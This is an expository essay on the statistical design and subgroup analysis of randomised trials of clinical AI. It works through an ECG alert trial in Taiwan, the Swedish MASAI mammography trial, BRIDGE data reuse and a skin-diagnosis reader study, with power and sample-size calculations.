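The hazard ratio among flagged patients was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). Among the others, the death rates imply a ratio of about 0.95, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.77 to 1.16. The abstract also reports an interaction test with P = 0.026, which is some direct evidence that the relative effect differed between the groups. A significant result in only one group would prove little without that test.

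That P value is higher than the 0.006 for hospital type at Yale, but the Taiwanese finding is more believable. Unlike the Yale investigators, the Taiwanese team chose the subgroup in advance, and they had an obvious reason to expect a larger effect among flagged patients.

The evidence that the system is harmless to unflagged patients is weaker. Lin called the similar outcomes in this group crucial, "suggesting that AI may not pose a potential risk". But the confidence interval for the change in their death rate runs from a fall of about 0.6 percentage points to a rise of about 0.4. A rise of 0.4 points would mean nearly 30 extra deaths among the 7,292 unflagged patients in the alert arm, compared with about 50 fewer among the flagged patients. Harm is conceivable because physicians could also read the low-risk reports, and a reassuring one might lead them to relax too soon.

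### What the alert may have changed

Flagged patients in the alert arm received more intensive care, more treatment for abnormal heart rhythms, and more heart scans and blood tests than flagged patients in the control arm. In the alert arm, 0.2% died from heart disease, compared with 2.4% in the control arm, a hazard ratio of 0.07. The confidence interval, 0.01 to 0.56, is very wide because there were about 16 of these deaths in the control arm and one or two in the alert arm. With three more in the alert arm, the reduction would have been around three quarters instead of over 90%.

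Mortality fell by 7.0 percentage points, but only 2.2 of those came from a drop in cardiac deaths. The rest came from a drop in deaths from other causes, so the alert probably did more than prompt treatment of heart disease. Topol considers the unknown mechanism the trial's main limitation.

Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved in the trial, suggested in the American Heart Association article that the benefit might come from closer attention and more testing rather than from the AI's predictions themselves. That would still be an effect of the alert, whose purpose is to direct attention, but the distinction matters to a hospital deciding what to buy. Because the control arm had no alert, the trial cannot show whether an alert based on a simpler score, such as one calculated from pulse and blood pressure, would have saved as many lives.

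A second trial, reported in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, gives some reason for caution. Researchers used an AI reading of the ECG to identify inpatients whose hearts might be pumping weakly. Mortality was 4.3% with the AI and 4.5% without it, and the difference was not significant among either flagged or unflagged patients. The AI also made no difference to how many patients had a heart scan, and even an accurate flag cannot help patients if their care stays the same.

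The researchers' centre has licensed the algorithm to a computer manufacturer, and 13 of the researchers may profit from its use outside Taiwan's military hospitals. This is another reason a trial by a different team would be valuable.

### Silent scores

An alert directly affects only the patients who trigger it, so the AI's output is a more natural way to divide patients than age or sex, which may be unrelated to how the system works.

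Silent scores let investigators identify the control patients whom the AI would have flagged. Without these scores, they could only compare flagged patients in the alert arm with all control patients, who are much healthier on average.

The comparison is fair only if the score comes from data that the alert could not have influenced. If an early alert leads physicians to order more ECGs, patients in the alert arm have more chances to cross the threshold later, and the two flagged groups are no longer comparable. Using the first ECG for everyone avoids this. In the Taiwan trial, the software flagged 8.9% of the alert arm and 8.6% of the control arm, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

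Investigators can also use silent scores to measure how well the AI predicts deaths when nobody acts on it. In the control arm, 23% of flagged patients died. They accounted for roughly 158 of the 342 deaths, so the AI missed more than half of the patients who died. The same calculation in the alert arm would be misleading, because each patient saved by an alert would look like a false alarm. With enough deaths, investigators could also check whether the AI misses more deaths in women or men, or in a particular ethnic group.

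### Grouping patients by risk

Trialists had reasons to group patients by predicted risk long before they tested clinical AI. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) set out guidance from a panel of 16 experts in *The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) Statement*. They object to the usual practice of dividing patients by one characteristic at a time, because patients differ in many ways at once. Grouping patients by every combination of characteristics soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups.

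The PATH method reduces all these characteristics to one number, the patient's risk of the outcome, ignoring treatment. Investigators take a risk model from earlier research or build one from the trial's own data without using which arm each patient was in. They divide patients into bands of predicted risk, often quarters, and compare the two arms within each band. They test whether the relative effect changes with risk and report the absolute effect in each band.

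If the Taiwanese alert had cut the death rate by a relative 17% in both groups, the rate would have fallen by about 3.9 percentage points among flagged patients and 0.4 points among unflagged patients. The actual reductions were 7.0 and 0.1 points, so a uniform relative effect would account for about half of the difference between the groups.

The National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019) describes this kind of analysis of the DANAMI-2 trial, which compared clot-dissolving drugs with angioplasty, a procedure to reopen the blocked artery, in 1,572 people with heart attacks. Angioplasty looked better overall and in each conventional subgroup. But when researchers grouped patients by their risk of dying, the high-risk minority benefited greatly from angioplasty, while the low-risk majority did slightly worse with it.

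Kent and colleagues recommend the method mainly for trials that show an overall effect, enrol patients whose risks vary widely, and test a treatment that carries some harm or burden. The Taiwanese trial fits these conditions fairly well, since intensive care is expensive and unpleasant. Its flagged and unflagged patients are in effect two risk groups, defined by a model that existed before the trial.

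In a drug trial, patients in every risk band receive the drug, but in Taiwan the score also decided who triggered a warning. Flagged patients may have gained more because they were at higher risk, because their physicians received a text message, or both. For the same reason, the trial cannot show whether a lower threshold would save more lives. To test that, investigators would have to randomise warnings for patients just below the current threshold.

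Selby, Maas and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs*, reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement. They judged 20 of 23 claims (87%) from risk-based analyses credible, compared with 10 of 31 (32%) from effect modelling, which searches directly for characteristics that change the treatment's effect. The gap is partly due to the scoring criteria, adapted from ICEMAN, which favour a single, well-supported effect modifier such as a risk score. Kent also co-wrote the review.

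### Differences at equal risk

Risk bands cannot separate patients who have the same risk but respond differently. If a band held equal numbers of men and women with a 20% risk of death, and an alert lowered that risk to 12% in the men but did nothing for the women, a risk-based analysis would show only the average fall, from 20% to 16%. The same could happen with ethnic groups, or with physicians who respond to alerts and those who ignore them.

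Selby and colleagues describe an example from trials of steroids for pneumonia. Risk models identified low-risk patients who would gain almost nothing from the steroids. But the steroids' relative effect depended on C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation in the blood, which the risk models did not include. An effect model that included it predicted no benefit for nearly half of the patients, those with lower levels, and performed better when tested on other trials.

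The investigators in Taiwan also divided the flagged patients by baseline characteristics, and Topol describes the effect as consistent across all the subgroups. With so few deaths, this is weak evidence that the effect was similar in each. Given the precision of the estimate for flagged patients, a comparison of two equal groups would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the alert had roughly halved the death rate in one group and had no effect in the other. Lin said that patients with less obvious signs of illness benefited most, because physicians would have treated the obviously ill intensively anyway. That is plausible, but 1,397 patients are rarely enough to confirm such a claim.

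Differences between physicians are even harder to detect, because each physician had on average about 18 flagged patients per arm. Of those 18, three would be expected to die with alerts and four without.

### Randomising only the flagged patients

Unflagged patients made up 91% of the Taiwanese trial and contributed almost nothing to the effect. If the alert did nothing for them, a 7-point benefit in the other 8.75% averages 0.61 points across all patients. With an average effect that small, the trial would have had only about a 50% chance of a significant overall result.

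The investigators would have needed about 32,000 patients to raise that chance to 80%, but only about 1,000 if all of them had been flagged. Deaths among unflagged patients are rare, so each unflagged patient adds less noise than a flagged one. If both groups died at the same rate, the ratio would be even larger.

This is the argument for scoring everyone first and randomising only the patients above the threshold, much as the COPD trial did. Hospitals would still have to record about 11,400 ECGs to find 1,000 flagged patients, but researchers would follow only those 1,000.

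However, a trial that enrols only flagged patients cannot detect false reassurance among unflagged patients. It also measures the effect at only one threshold and for one version of the software. A trial of 1,000 flagged patients is large enough to detect the average effect among them but too small to compare men with women or one hospital with another. Investigators who care about such differences should give up some of the reduction in sample size and enrol more flagged patients.

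### Randomising where two strategies disagree

A similar design can compare two alerts, which is needed to address Khera's objection. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2013), in *Comparing diagnostic tests*, studied trials in which everyone has both tests and researchers follow up only the people whose results differ. People whose results agree would receive the same care either way, so their outcomes cannot show which test is better.

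Suppose a hospital wants to compare the AI's reading of the ECG with an ordinary early-warning score based on pulse, blood pressure and breathing. It runs both silently on every patient. Each flags 10% of patients, and they agree on half of those:

- Both flag 5% of patients, who trigger an alert and stay out of the comparison.
- Neither flags 85%, who also stay out.
- The AI alone flags 5%, and the early-warning score alone flags another 5%. For these patients, chance decides which of the two the hospital follows.

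Suppose an alert lowers mortality by 7 percentage points among patients whom only the AI flags, and by 3 points among those whom only the early-warning score flags. If each group makes up half of the randomised patients, following the AI instead of the score lowers their mortality by an average of 2 points, because the 7-point benefit in one half is partly offset by the loss of the 3-point benefit in the other. Over all patients in the hospital, the reduction would be 0.2 points, which a conventional trial would be unlikely to detect.

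The average can mislead here too, because it would also be 2 points if the AI's alerts gave a benefit of 2 points and the early-warning alerts did 2 points of harm. A hospital should probably use both systems if both kinds of alert help, but switch the early-warning score off if its alerts do harm. Investigators therefore need to report the two kinds of disagreement separately, with enough patients of each kind. The design also assumes that physicians respond the same way to an alert whichever system sent it.

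### Narrowing recruitment during a trial

Sometimes investigators suspect that only some patients benefit but don't know which. *The Tip of the Iceberg*, an article on critical-care trials, attributes many negative results to enrolling people who share a diagnosis but differ in their underlying biology, so that those who benefit are mixed with those who don't. It proposes predictive enrichment, which means enrolling the patients who are likely to respond, as cancer researchers did when they tested the drug trastuzumab in patients whose tumours had the HER2 protein.

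Adaptive enrichment postpones the choice of subgroups until an interim analysis. Investigators start with a broad group of patients. In the protocol, they name the candidate subgroups and a rule for dropping them. At the interim analysis they apply the rule and then recruit only from the subgroups that look promising. The final analysis combines patients from before and after the change, with a correction for having had several chances to find an effect. Without that correction, false positives become more common, and the estimate in the chosen subgroup tends to be too high because investigators chose it for its promising early results.

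Interim subgroup results are very noisy, so the rule can easily drop patients who benefit. Suppose a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a benefit that is the same in everyone, and it drops any subgroup whose estimated benefit is below zero at the halfway point. It would wrongly drop at least one subgroup about 16% of the time with two equal subgroups, and about half the time with four. Once recruitment from a subgroup stops, the mistake is hard to discover.

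Adaptive enrichment suits an AI alert best when there are few subgroups and a strong reason to expect the benefit to differ between them. For example, it is much safer to stop recruiting unflagged patients halfway through a trial than to stop recruiting women because of a handful of deaths.

### Reusing patients from an earlier trial

The software tested in a trial may be out of date by the time the trial ends. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (Nercessian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called BRIDGE for testing the next version. In this design, researchers randomise only flagged patients and check where the old and new models agree.

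Investigators begin with a finished trial of the old model, in which chance decided whether flagged patients received an intervention. They run the new model on the stored data of those patients. What happens next depends on the two outputs:

| Old model | New model | What the investigators do |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Reuse results from the old trial, and recruit only to cover any shortfall |
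| Does not flag | Flags | Recruit new patients and randomise them |
| Flags | Does not flag | Leave out |
| Does not flag | Does not flag | Leave out |

They then estimate the effect in everyone whom the new model flags. If c is the share of these patients whom the old model also flags, the calculation is:

effect = c × (effect where both models flag) + (1 − c) × (effect where only the new model flags)

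Nercessian and colleagues compared two breast screening models: Mirai, a newer model that estimates cancer risk from mammograms, and its predecessor by the same developers. They ran both on 130,712 mammograms from San Francisco and flagged the 5% with the highest scores from each model. The older model also flagged 46.6% of the patients whom Mirai flagged.

The simulated trial offered flagged women either an extra MRI scan or ordinary mammography. Assuming a 2% rate of cancer and a 30% reduction with MRI, a conventional trial would need 20,392 patients for 80% power. BRIDGE could reuse data from 9,503 patients in the earlier trial, leaving 10,889 to recruit and saving about $2.85 million in scans.

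The 46.6% cut in enrolment equals the overlap between the models, so it depends on how alike they are. Two models that predicted heart problems from ECGs overlapped by 49.6%, and two sepsis models by 64.8%. Mirai overlapped by 2.5% with a model that estimated breast density instead of cancer risk, so reusing that model's trial would barely reduce enrolment.

BRIDGE also requires that patients whom both models flag would fare the same in a new trial as they did in the old one. Nercessian and colleagues provide a checklist for this. The two trials should have similar patients, the same definition of the outcome and the same intervention, and clinicians should follow the AI's recommendations in both. There should be no spillover, and a flag should lead to the same care whichever model produced it.

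Changes in medical practice can break these conditions. Nercessian and colleagues give the example of tamoxifen, a drug that lowers the risk of breast cancer. If more high-risk women now take it, an extra MRI scan will find fewer cancers. If this has halved the benefit of MRI from 0.6 to 0.3 points, BRIDGE would still estimate 0.44 points, almost 50% above the true benefit, because it gives the old results 46.6% of the weight.

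The last condition, that a flag always leads to the same care, is doubtful for alerts like the one in Taiwan. An MRI trial's protocol can specify what happens to flagged patients, but the Taiwanese physicians decided for themselves, and they may act on more warnings from a model they have come to trust. Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, also use an earlier trial to evaluate a new model, but they account for how a model's effect depends on users' trust in it. Their method may yield only a range of possible effects, which seems more appropriate than a single estimate when trust is likely to change.

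BRIDGE can include even fewer patients from small subgroups than a conventional trial would. If an ethnic minority makes up 5% of the women eligible for the breast trial, a conventional trial would enrol about 1,020 of them. At a 2% cancer rate, they would have around 19 cancers, already too few to estimate an effect. If the minority made up only 2% of the old trial, BRIDGE would include about 734 minority women, 190 from the old data and 544 newly enrolled. Nercessian and colleagues warn that reusing data can carry such under-representation forward. They suggest reweighting, which corrects the minority's share of the average but does not add patients.

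Differences between the two groups of flagged patients also become hard to interpret. If all the patients whom both models flag come from the old trial, and all those whom only the new model flags come from the new trial, a difference in effect could be due to the patients or to the years between the trials. The women whom only the old model flagged are missing, although they stand to lose their extra scan. In the simulation, there would be about as many of them as newly flagged women.

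Investigators could instead recruit all 20,392 patients and add the 9,503 from the earlier trial, which would give them 47% more patients for subgroup analyses. However, none of the added patients would be women whom only the new model flags, and the investigators would give up the savings that are BRIDGE's main attraction.

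## AI-supported mammography in Sweden: what 106,000 participants can and cannot show

The trials at Yale and in Taiwan had too few patients in the subgroups that mattered. The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) is a good test of how far larger trials can solve this problem. It randomised nearly 106,000 women individually, about 18 times as many people as the first Yale trial. The full results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), which compared the two arms after two years of follow-up.

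### One radiologist or two

In the control arm, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Swedish screening. In the AI arm, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, and one read the rest, according to the trial's registration as copied in BiotechHunter's *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)*. The program also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests. AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) reports that 16 radiologists read the mammograms from four sites in southwest Sweden, and that the investigators turned away nobody who came for screening.

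Most women in the AI arm therefore had one reader instead of two, and the main question was whether more cancers would be missed. The investigators counted interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The trial was designed to test non-inferiority, meaning that AI-supported screening was not worse than standard screening by more than a fixed margin, in this case 20%. To meet that standard, the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates had to be below 1.20.

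| | AI arm | Control arm | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) | Ratio 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | 98.5% (98.4 to 98.6) | p = 0.88 |

AI-supported screening narrowly passed the trial's non-inferiority test. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant (p = 0.41). The absolute reduction was 0.21 per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a confidence interval of 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

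Sensitivity is the share of all cancers that screening found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall. Sensitivity rose mainly because screening with AI found more cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports detection rates of 6.4 per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and a 44% fall in radiologists' reading workload. Together with the sensitivities above, these rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI arm and 262 in the control arm. Radiologists using AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer interval cancers emerged after screening. Even if the number of interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 78%.

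Some of the other 65 or so cancers might have been found at the next screening round, and some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks overdiagnosis is unlikely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is encouraging, but the trial covered only one round of screening, so it cannot show whether overdiagnosis occurred.

### Age, breast density and type of cancer

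AI-supported screening could pass the test on average without passing it in each subgroup. If the women had been split into two halves with equal numbers of interval cancers, and the ratio had been 0.88 in both, each half's confidence interval would have had an upper limit of about 1.34, so neither half would have met the 20% margin.

Gommers and colleagues planned to compare sensitivity by age, breast density and type of cancer. They describe the gain in sensitivity with AI as consistent across age and density. Density matters because dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that sensitivity in women with extremely dense breasts was 71.1% with AI and 60.0% without it. This estimated gain of 11 points is larger than the overall gain of 6.7 points, but it is based on few cancers. If a tenth of the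 cancers in each arm were in such breasts, the confidence interval would range from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 32.

"Consistent" is also a weak finding for larger groups. If half of the trial's roughly 775 cancers were in dense breasts, the difference in gain between dense and other breasts would have a standard error of about 6 points. The trial could not reliably distinguish a gain of 6.7 points in both groups from a gain of 12 in one and 1 in the other.

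Sensitivity for invasive cancer was 78.3% with AI and 70.9% without it. AI did not improve sensitivity for in-situ cancer, which has not spread into the surrounding tissue. The published figures imply that screening found about 68 of 75 in-situ cancers with AI and 45 of 49 without it, or roughly 91% and 92%. Screening missed few of these cancers in either arm, so there was little room for improvement.

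The trial also classified the interval cancers by size and biology. The ratios below are rates in the AI arm divided by rates in the control arm. The first confidence interval is published, and the others are calculated from the counts.

| Interval cancers | AI arm | Control arm | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 93 | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
| Invasive | 75 | 89 | 0.84 (0.62 to 1.14) |
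| Larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 | 0.79 (0.52 to 1.21) |
| Invasive, other than luminal A | 43 | 59 | 0.73 (0.49 to 1.08) |
| Luminal B | 23 | 30 | 0.76 (0.44 to 1.32) |
| Triple-negative | 12 | 16 | 0.75 (0.35 to 1.58) |
| HER2-positive and ER-positive | 5 | 7 | 0.71 (0.23 to 2.24) |

Luminal A tumours usually grow slowly, so the fourth row covers the more dangerous invasive cancers. Hall takes the 27% fall in that row as a sign that AI reduced aggressive cancers more than others. Supporting that claim requires testing whether the effect differed between cancer types. There were 39 other interval cancers in the AI arm and 34 in the control arm. Comparing the AI-to-control ratios for the two groups of cancers gives a p-value of about 0.14, so the difference may well be due to chance.

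Cancer types also differ from subgroups based on age or density, because nobody knows at randomisation which women will have, for example, a triple-negative tumour. The comparison between arms is fair if the denominator is all the women in each arm, as it is in the table. Sensitivity within a cancer type is harder to interpret, because its denominator includes the extra cancers that AI helped to find.

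### How many women a test by breast density would take

Suppose investigators want to know whether the AI's effect on interval cancers differs between women with dense breasts and other women. In an American cohort of 111,143 women described by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), 41% had dense breasts. Interval cancers are more common in this group, partly because dense tissue hides tumours and partly because the tumours may grow faster, as *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers* explains. A reasonable assumption is that 40% of women have dense breasts and that they have 60% of the interval cancers. Two quite different situations would then produce exactly the rates that MASAI observed:

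| Women | Interval cancers per 1,000 without AI | With AI, if it helps only in dense breasts | With AI, if it helps in dense breasts and harms in others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense breasts (40%) | 2.64 | 2.11 (down 20%) | 1.76 (down 33%) |
| Other women (60%) | 1.17 | 1.17 (no change) | 1.41 (up 20%) |
| All | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.55 |

In the last column, most women would be better off without the AI, yet the trial as a whole would still find it non-inferior.

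For a rare outcome, the variance of the logarithm of a ratio between two arms is about 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of events in the arms. Comparing the ratios in two subgroups involves four such counts, so the variance is

1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

where c and d are the events in the second subgroup. The number of women does not appear in the formula. More women help only because more of them get cancer.

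If the AI helps only women with dense breasts, the ratios to compare are 0.80 for them and 1.00 for other women. A trial would need about 2,600 interval cancers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At MASAI's rates, that means 1.57 million women, nearly 15 times as many as the trial had. MASAI had about an 11% chance of detecting it. Testing the difference in cancers per 1,000 women would require fewer women, about 890,000, partly because those with dense breasts start from a higher rate.

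If the AI helps women with dense breasts and harms other women, with ratios of 0.67 and 1.20, a trial would need about 370 interval cancers among 226,000 women to detect the difference reliably. MASAI had 175, which gave it a 48% chance of detecting even this difference.

The first Yale trial had an eighteenth as many participants but about 1,270 primary outcomes, seven times as many as MASAI's interval cancers, because its patients were already ill. Within MASAI too, the precision of a subgroup comparison depends on which outcome the investigators choose. For two subgroups with equal numbers of events, E in total, the standard error of the comparison is about 4/√E. This gives the smallest difference that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting:

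| Outcome | Events in both arms | Smallest detectable ratio between the effects in two equal subgroups |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | about 1,600 | 1.3 |
| Cancers found at screening | about 600 | 1.6 |
| Interval cancers | 175 | 2.3 |
| Triple-negative interval cancers | 28 | 8.3 |

A ratio of 2.3 would mean, for example, that AI nearly halved interval cancers in one group and raised them by 23% in the other. MASAI is therefore a good trial for testing whether AI causes more false alarms in younger women than in older ones, but a poor one for testing whether AI misses dangerous cancers more often in one group than in another, which most women would probably rather know.

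The trial was also limited by having only 16 radiologists, all but two of whom had more than five years' experience. It therefore cannot show whether a less experienced radiologist, reading alone with the AI, would do as well, and having the same 16 read another 100,000 mammograms would not change that.

### Groups that nobody recorded

Enrolling more women would not show whether the effect of AI-supported screening differs by a characteristic missing from the data. MASAI did not record race or ethnicity, and its subgroup analyses did not cover income or education. Swedish population registers hold data on education, income and country of birth, which researchers could perhaps link to the trial later, although country of birth is a crude substitute for ethnicity. Registers cannot provide results for women who never attended screening, and these women may differ from those who did.

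*Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of 27 studies, gives some reason to look for subgroup effects. It found that some AI systems had lower sensitivity in minority patients, though the studies varied and few were informative about mammography.

Missing data of this kind are normal in AI trials. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials. Of these, 83 reported participants' sex but only 22 reported race or ethnicity, and 18 of those 22 took place in the United States. The median trial had 359 patients, so most were too small to compare ethnic groups, even with complete records.

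In a newer review of heart disease and stroke trials, *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of 31 trials (35%) reported race or ethnicity. None of the 13 trials in Asia did, including the Taiwanese ECG trial. The share is higher than Han and colleagues' 26%, but the reviews cover different specialties, so the difference is not good evidence of progress. Unlike most reviews, Ong and colleagues' also reports how many parallel-group trials randomised individuals (22 of 27).

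Subgroup reporting is worse in the studies that come before trials. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) covers 545 accuracy studies of radiology software already on sale. Only 45 gave the racial or ethnic mix of their patients, and eight gave results for each group. Among 73 breast studies, 11 reported accuracy for any demographic subgroup, and recent studies were no more likely to do so than older ones.

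Walston and colleagues also show how little an overall figure guarantees. If a subgroup makes up a share x of the patients, the lowest sensitivity it could have is

1 − (1 − overall sensitivity)/x

Strictly, x should be the subgroup's share of patients who have the disease. Overall sensitivity in MASAI's AI arm was 80.5%, so a group with 40% of the cancers could have had a sensitivity as low as 51%. For a group with less than 19.5% of the cancers, the lower limit is zero. Nobody expects sensitivities this low, but the overall figure alone cannot rule them out.

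### What the reporting rules ask for

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items for AI trials, known as CONSORT-AI, to CONSORT, the standard reporting checklist for randomised trials. The items cover the software version, the quality of the input data and how the output contributed to decisions, among other things, but none covers results by subgroup.

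The closest item, on performance errors, asks investigators to describe any analysis of the AI's mistakes or justify not doing one. In their discussion, Liu and colleagues encourage investigators to explore whether error rates differ between population subgroups, but do not require it. In *Reporting Quality of AI Intervention in Randomized Controlled Trials in Primary Care*, Zhong, Zhu and Huang (2025) found that only 2 of 19 trials met the performance-error item.

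The general CONSORT checklist includes items for a table of participants' demographic characteristics, the methods for any subgroup analyses, and their results, with planned analyses distinguished from exploratory ones. But it does not specify which characteristics belong in the table, and a trial with no subgroup analyses can comply fully. CONSORT-AI also has an item on the expertise users need, but none on results by level of expertise, so a trial report could satisfy every item and still leave out any difference between junior and senior doctors.

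A decent argument for this restraint is that requiring a trial of 359 patients to test ten subgroups would mostly produce false positives. A better rule would be for trials to report the number of participants and events in each arm for a few standard subgroups, without having to test them. These counts would be valuable to anyone who later combined 20 such trials, though nearly useless in one small trial.

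### Larger trials and pooled data

MASAI is the largest trial of its kind so far, but larger ones are planned. In February 2025, the British government announced the EDITH trial of AI in breast screening, with plans to include nearly 700,000 women. Researchers in the United States plan to include hundreds of thousands of mammograms in another trial, PRISM.

At MASAI's rates, 700,000 women would have about 1,160 interval cancers. A trial that split these women equally between two arms would almost certainly detect the harmful pattern in the density example, where AI helps women with dense breasts and harms the others. It would have a little under a 50% chance of detecting the milder pattern. The real chance may be higher, because Britain screens women every three years and more interval cancers would have time to appear. The chance would be lower for any single product if the trial divided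 the women among several AI systems.

Combining trials can reveal smaller subgroup differences than a single trial can. In an individual patient data meta-analysis, investigators obtain each participant's record from several trials, estimate the difference in effect between subgroups within each trial, and average those differences, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Each comparison stays randomised because it is made within a trial. This is safer than comparing a trial that enrolled many women with dense breasts with another that enrolled few, since the two may also differ in their software, radiologists and screening interval. MASAI and two trials of 700,000 women each would together come close to the 1.57 million women needed to detect the milder pattern.

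However, pooling requires several trials with results. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, MASAI was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported any when its full results came out. In cardiovascular care, Ong and colleagues could combine no more than four trials for any outcome and considered that too few for subgroup analysis. Investigators also have to measure the same characteristics in the same way. A pooled analysis by breast density works only if the trials classify density alike, and MASAI's current data cannot contribute to an analysis by ethnicity.

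Even then, a trial could not reliably detect different effects in small groups. Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 5% of the women screened, with the same interval cancer rate as everyone else, and the AI cuts interval cancers by 20% in the majority but has no effect in the minority. Investigators who enrolled whoever came for screening would need about 8 million women to detect that difference. They would need far fewer if they deliberately recruited more women from the minority and chose an outcome more common than interval cancer.

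## AI help with skin diagnosis: sampling patients and doctors to compare groups

A screening trial enrols whoever comes for screening, so it includes few people from small groups. Investigators who test AI on stored images can choose which patients to include. Even if only a tenth of a clinic's patients have dark skin, the investigators can make them half of the test cases. In one such design, the crossed reader experiment, many clinicians, called readers, judge a fixed set of cases with and without the AI's output.

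Choosing the cases also lets researchers separate characteristics that go together in practice. *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026) points out that if an AI system fails on a dark-skinned patient with eczema, the cause may be the skin tone or the absence of eczema from the training data. Showing the same diseases in light and dark skin removes much of this ambiguity. Researchers can also choose rare patients whom an ordinary trial would hardly ever enrol. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, seven radiologists read X-rays of children with osteogenesis imperfecta, or brittle-bone disease.

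Each doctor also serves as their own control, so differences in skill and case difficulty cancel out and the study needs far fewer readings. Suppose AI raises accuracy from 13% to 22% by changing 10% of answers from wrong to right and 1% from right to wrong. Comparing the same doctors' answers to the same cases, with and without AI, then takes a little over a third as many readings as comparing two separate sets of answers.

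But a doctor who sees the same case twice may remember it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analysed data from two designs, only one of which repeated cases. In that design, 33 radiologists read the same 60 chest X-ray cases in four sessions, two weeks apart, and the sessions in which they had AI help were randomised for each case. In the other, 107 radiologists read 60 cases once each, a random half of them with AI. The second design avoids the memory problem but compares different cases, so it needs more readings.

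### Light and dark skin

The best-known experiment of this kind in dermatology is by Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. They recruited 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors, mostly through an online platform for physicians. The test had 364 images of 46 skin diseases, and eight of those diseases accounted for 78% of the images. The images were spread almost evenly over the six skin types of the Fitzpatrick scale, and the two darkest types made up 32%. The main analysis used the first ten answers from each of the 296 dermatologists and 350 primary-care doctors who passed an attention check and completed at least ten images.

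Doctors typed up to three diagnoses for each image. If the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, they then saw it and could put it first, add it to their list or ignore it. The design is a before-and-after comparison rather than a fully crossed one, because the answer with AI always came second. But doctors could change their answers only by accepting the AI's suggestion, so the improvement could not have come from doctors reconsidering on their own.

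The AI gave the right answer for 47% of the images. Half of the doctors used an artificially improved version with 84% accuracy, which Groh and colleagues created to anticipate better systems. The results below are for the ordinary version and the eight main diseases. The last column shows how much the AI's effect on the gap between light and dark skin differed between the two kinds of doctor.

| Measure | Generalists | Dermatologists | Difference in the AI's effect on the gap |
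|---|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct, without and with AI | 13% to 22% | 27% to 36% | |
| Change in the light–dark gap | 5 points wider (P = 0.008) | about 1 point wider | 4 points (P = 0.227) |
| Any listed diagnosis correct, without and with AI | 17% to 47% | 37% to 60% | |
| Change in the light–dark gap | 5 points wider (P = 0.048) | about 3 points narrower | 8 points (P = 0.034) |

Dark-skinned patients still gained from the AI. Generalists improved by 9 points on average, with a 5-point difference between light and dark skin, so they improved by roughly 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark skin. The gap also widened in relative terms, with increases of about 75% on light skin and 50% on dark skin.

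The AI itself was about equally accurate on dark skin (58%) and light skin (56%) for the main diseases, so testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem. Groh and colleagues suggest that the AI prompted generalists to consider diagnoses that they did not know how to rule out in dark skin. They also found that, without AI, generalists who saw mostly or only white patients were 7 points less accurate on dark skin than on light, which fits this explanation.

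The claim that AI widened the gap for generalists but not for dermatologists is about a three-way difference, between AI and no AI, light and dark skin, and two kinds of doctor:

(gain on light skin − gain on dark skin) among generalists − (gain on light skin − gain on dark skin) among dermatologists

For the first diagnosis, this comes to 5 − 1, or 4 points, with a confidence interval of about −2.5 to +10.5, so the experiment did not establish that the two kinds of doctor differ. The evidence for a difference is better when any listed diagnosis counts, but P = 0.034 is not strong evidence when it comes from one of two outcomes. The widening among generalists is better supported.

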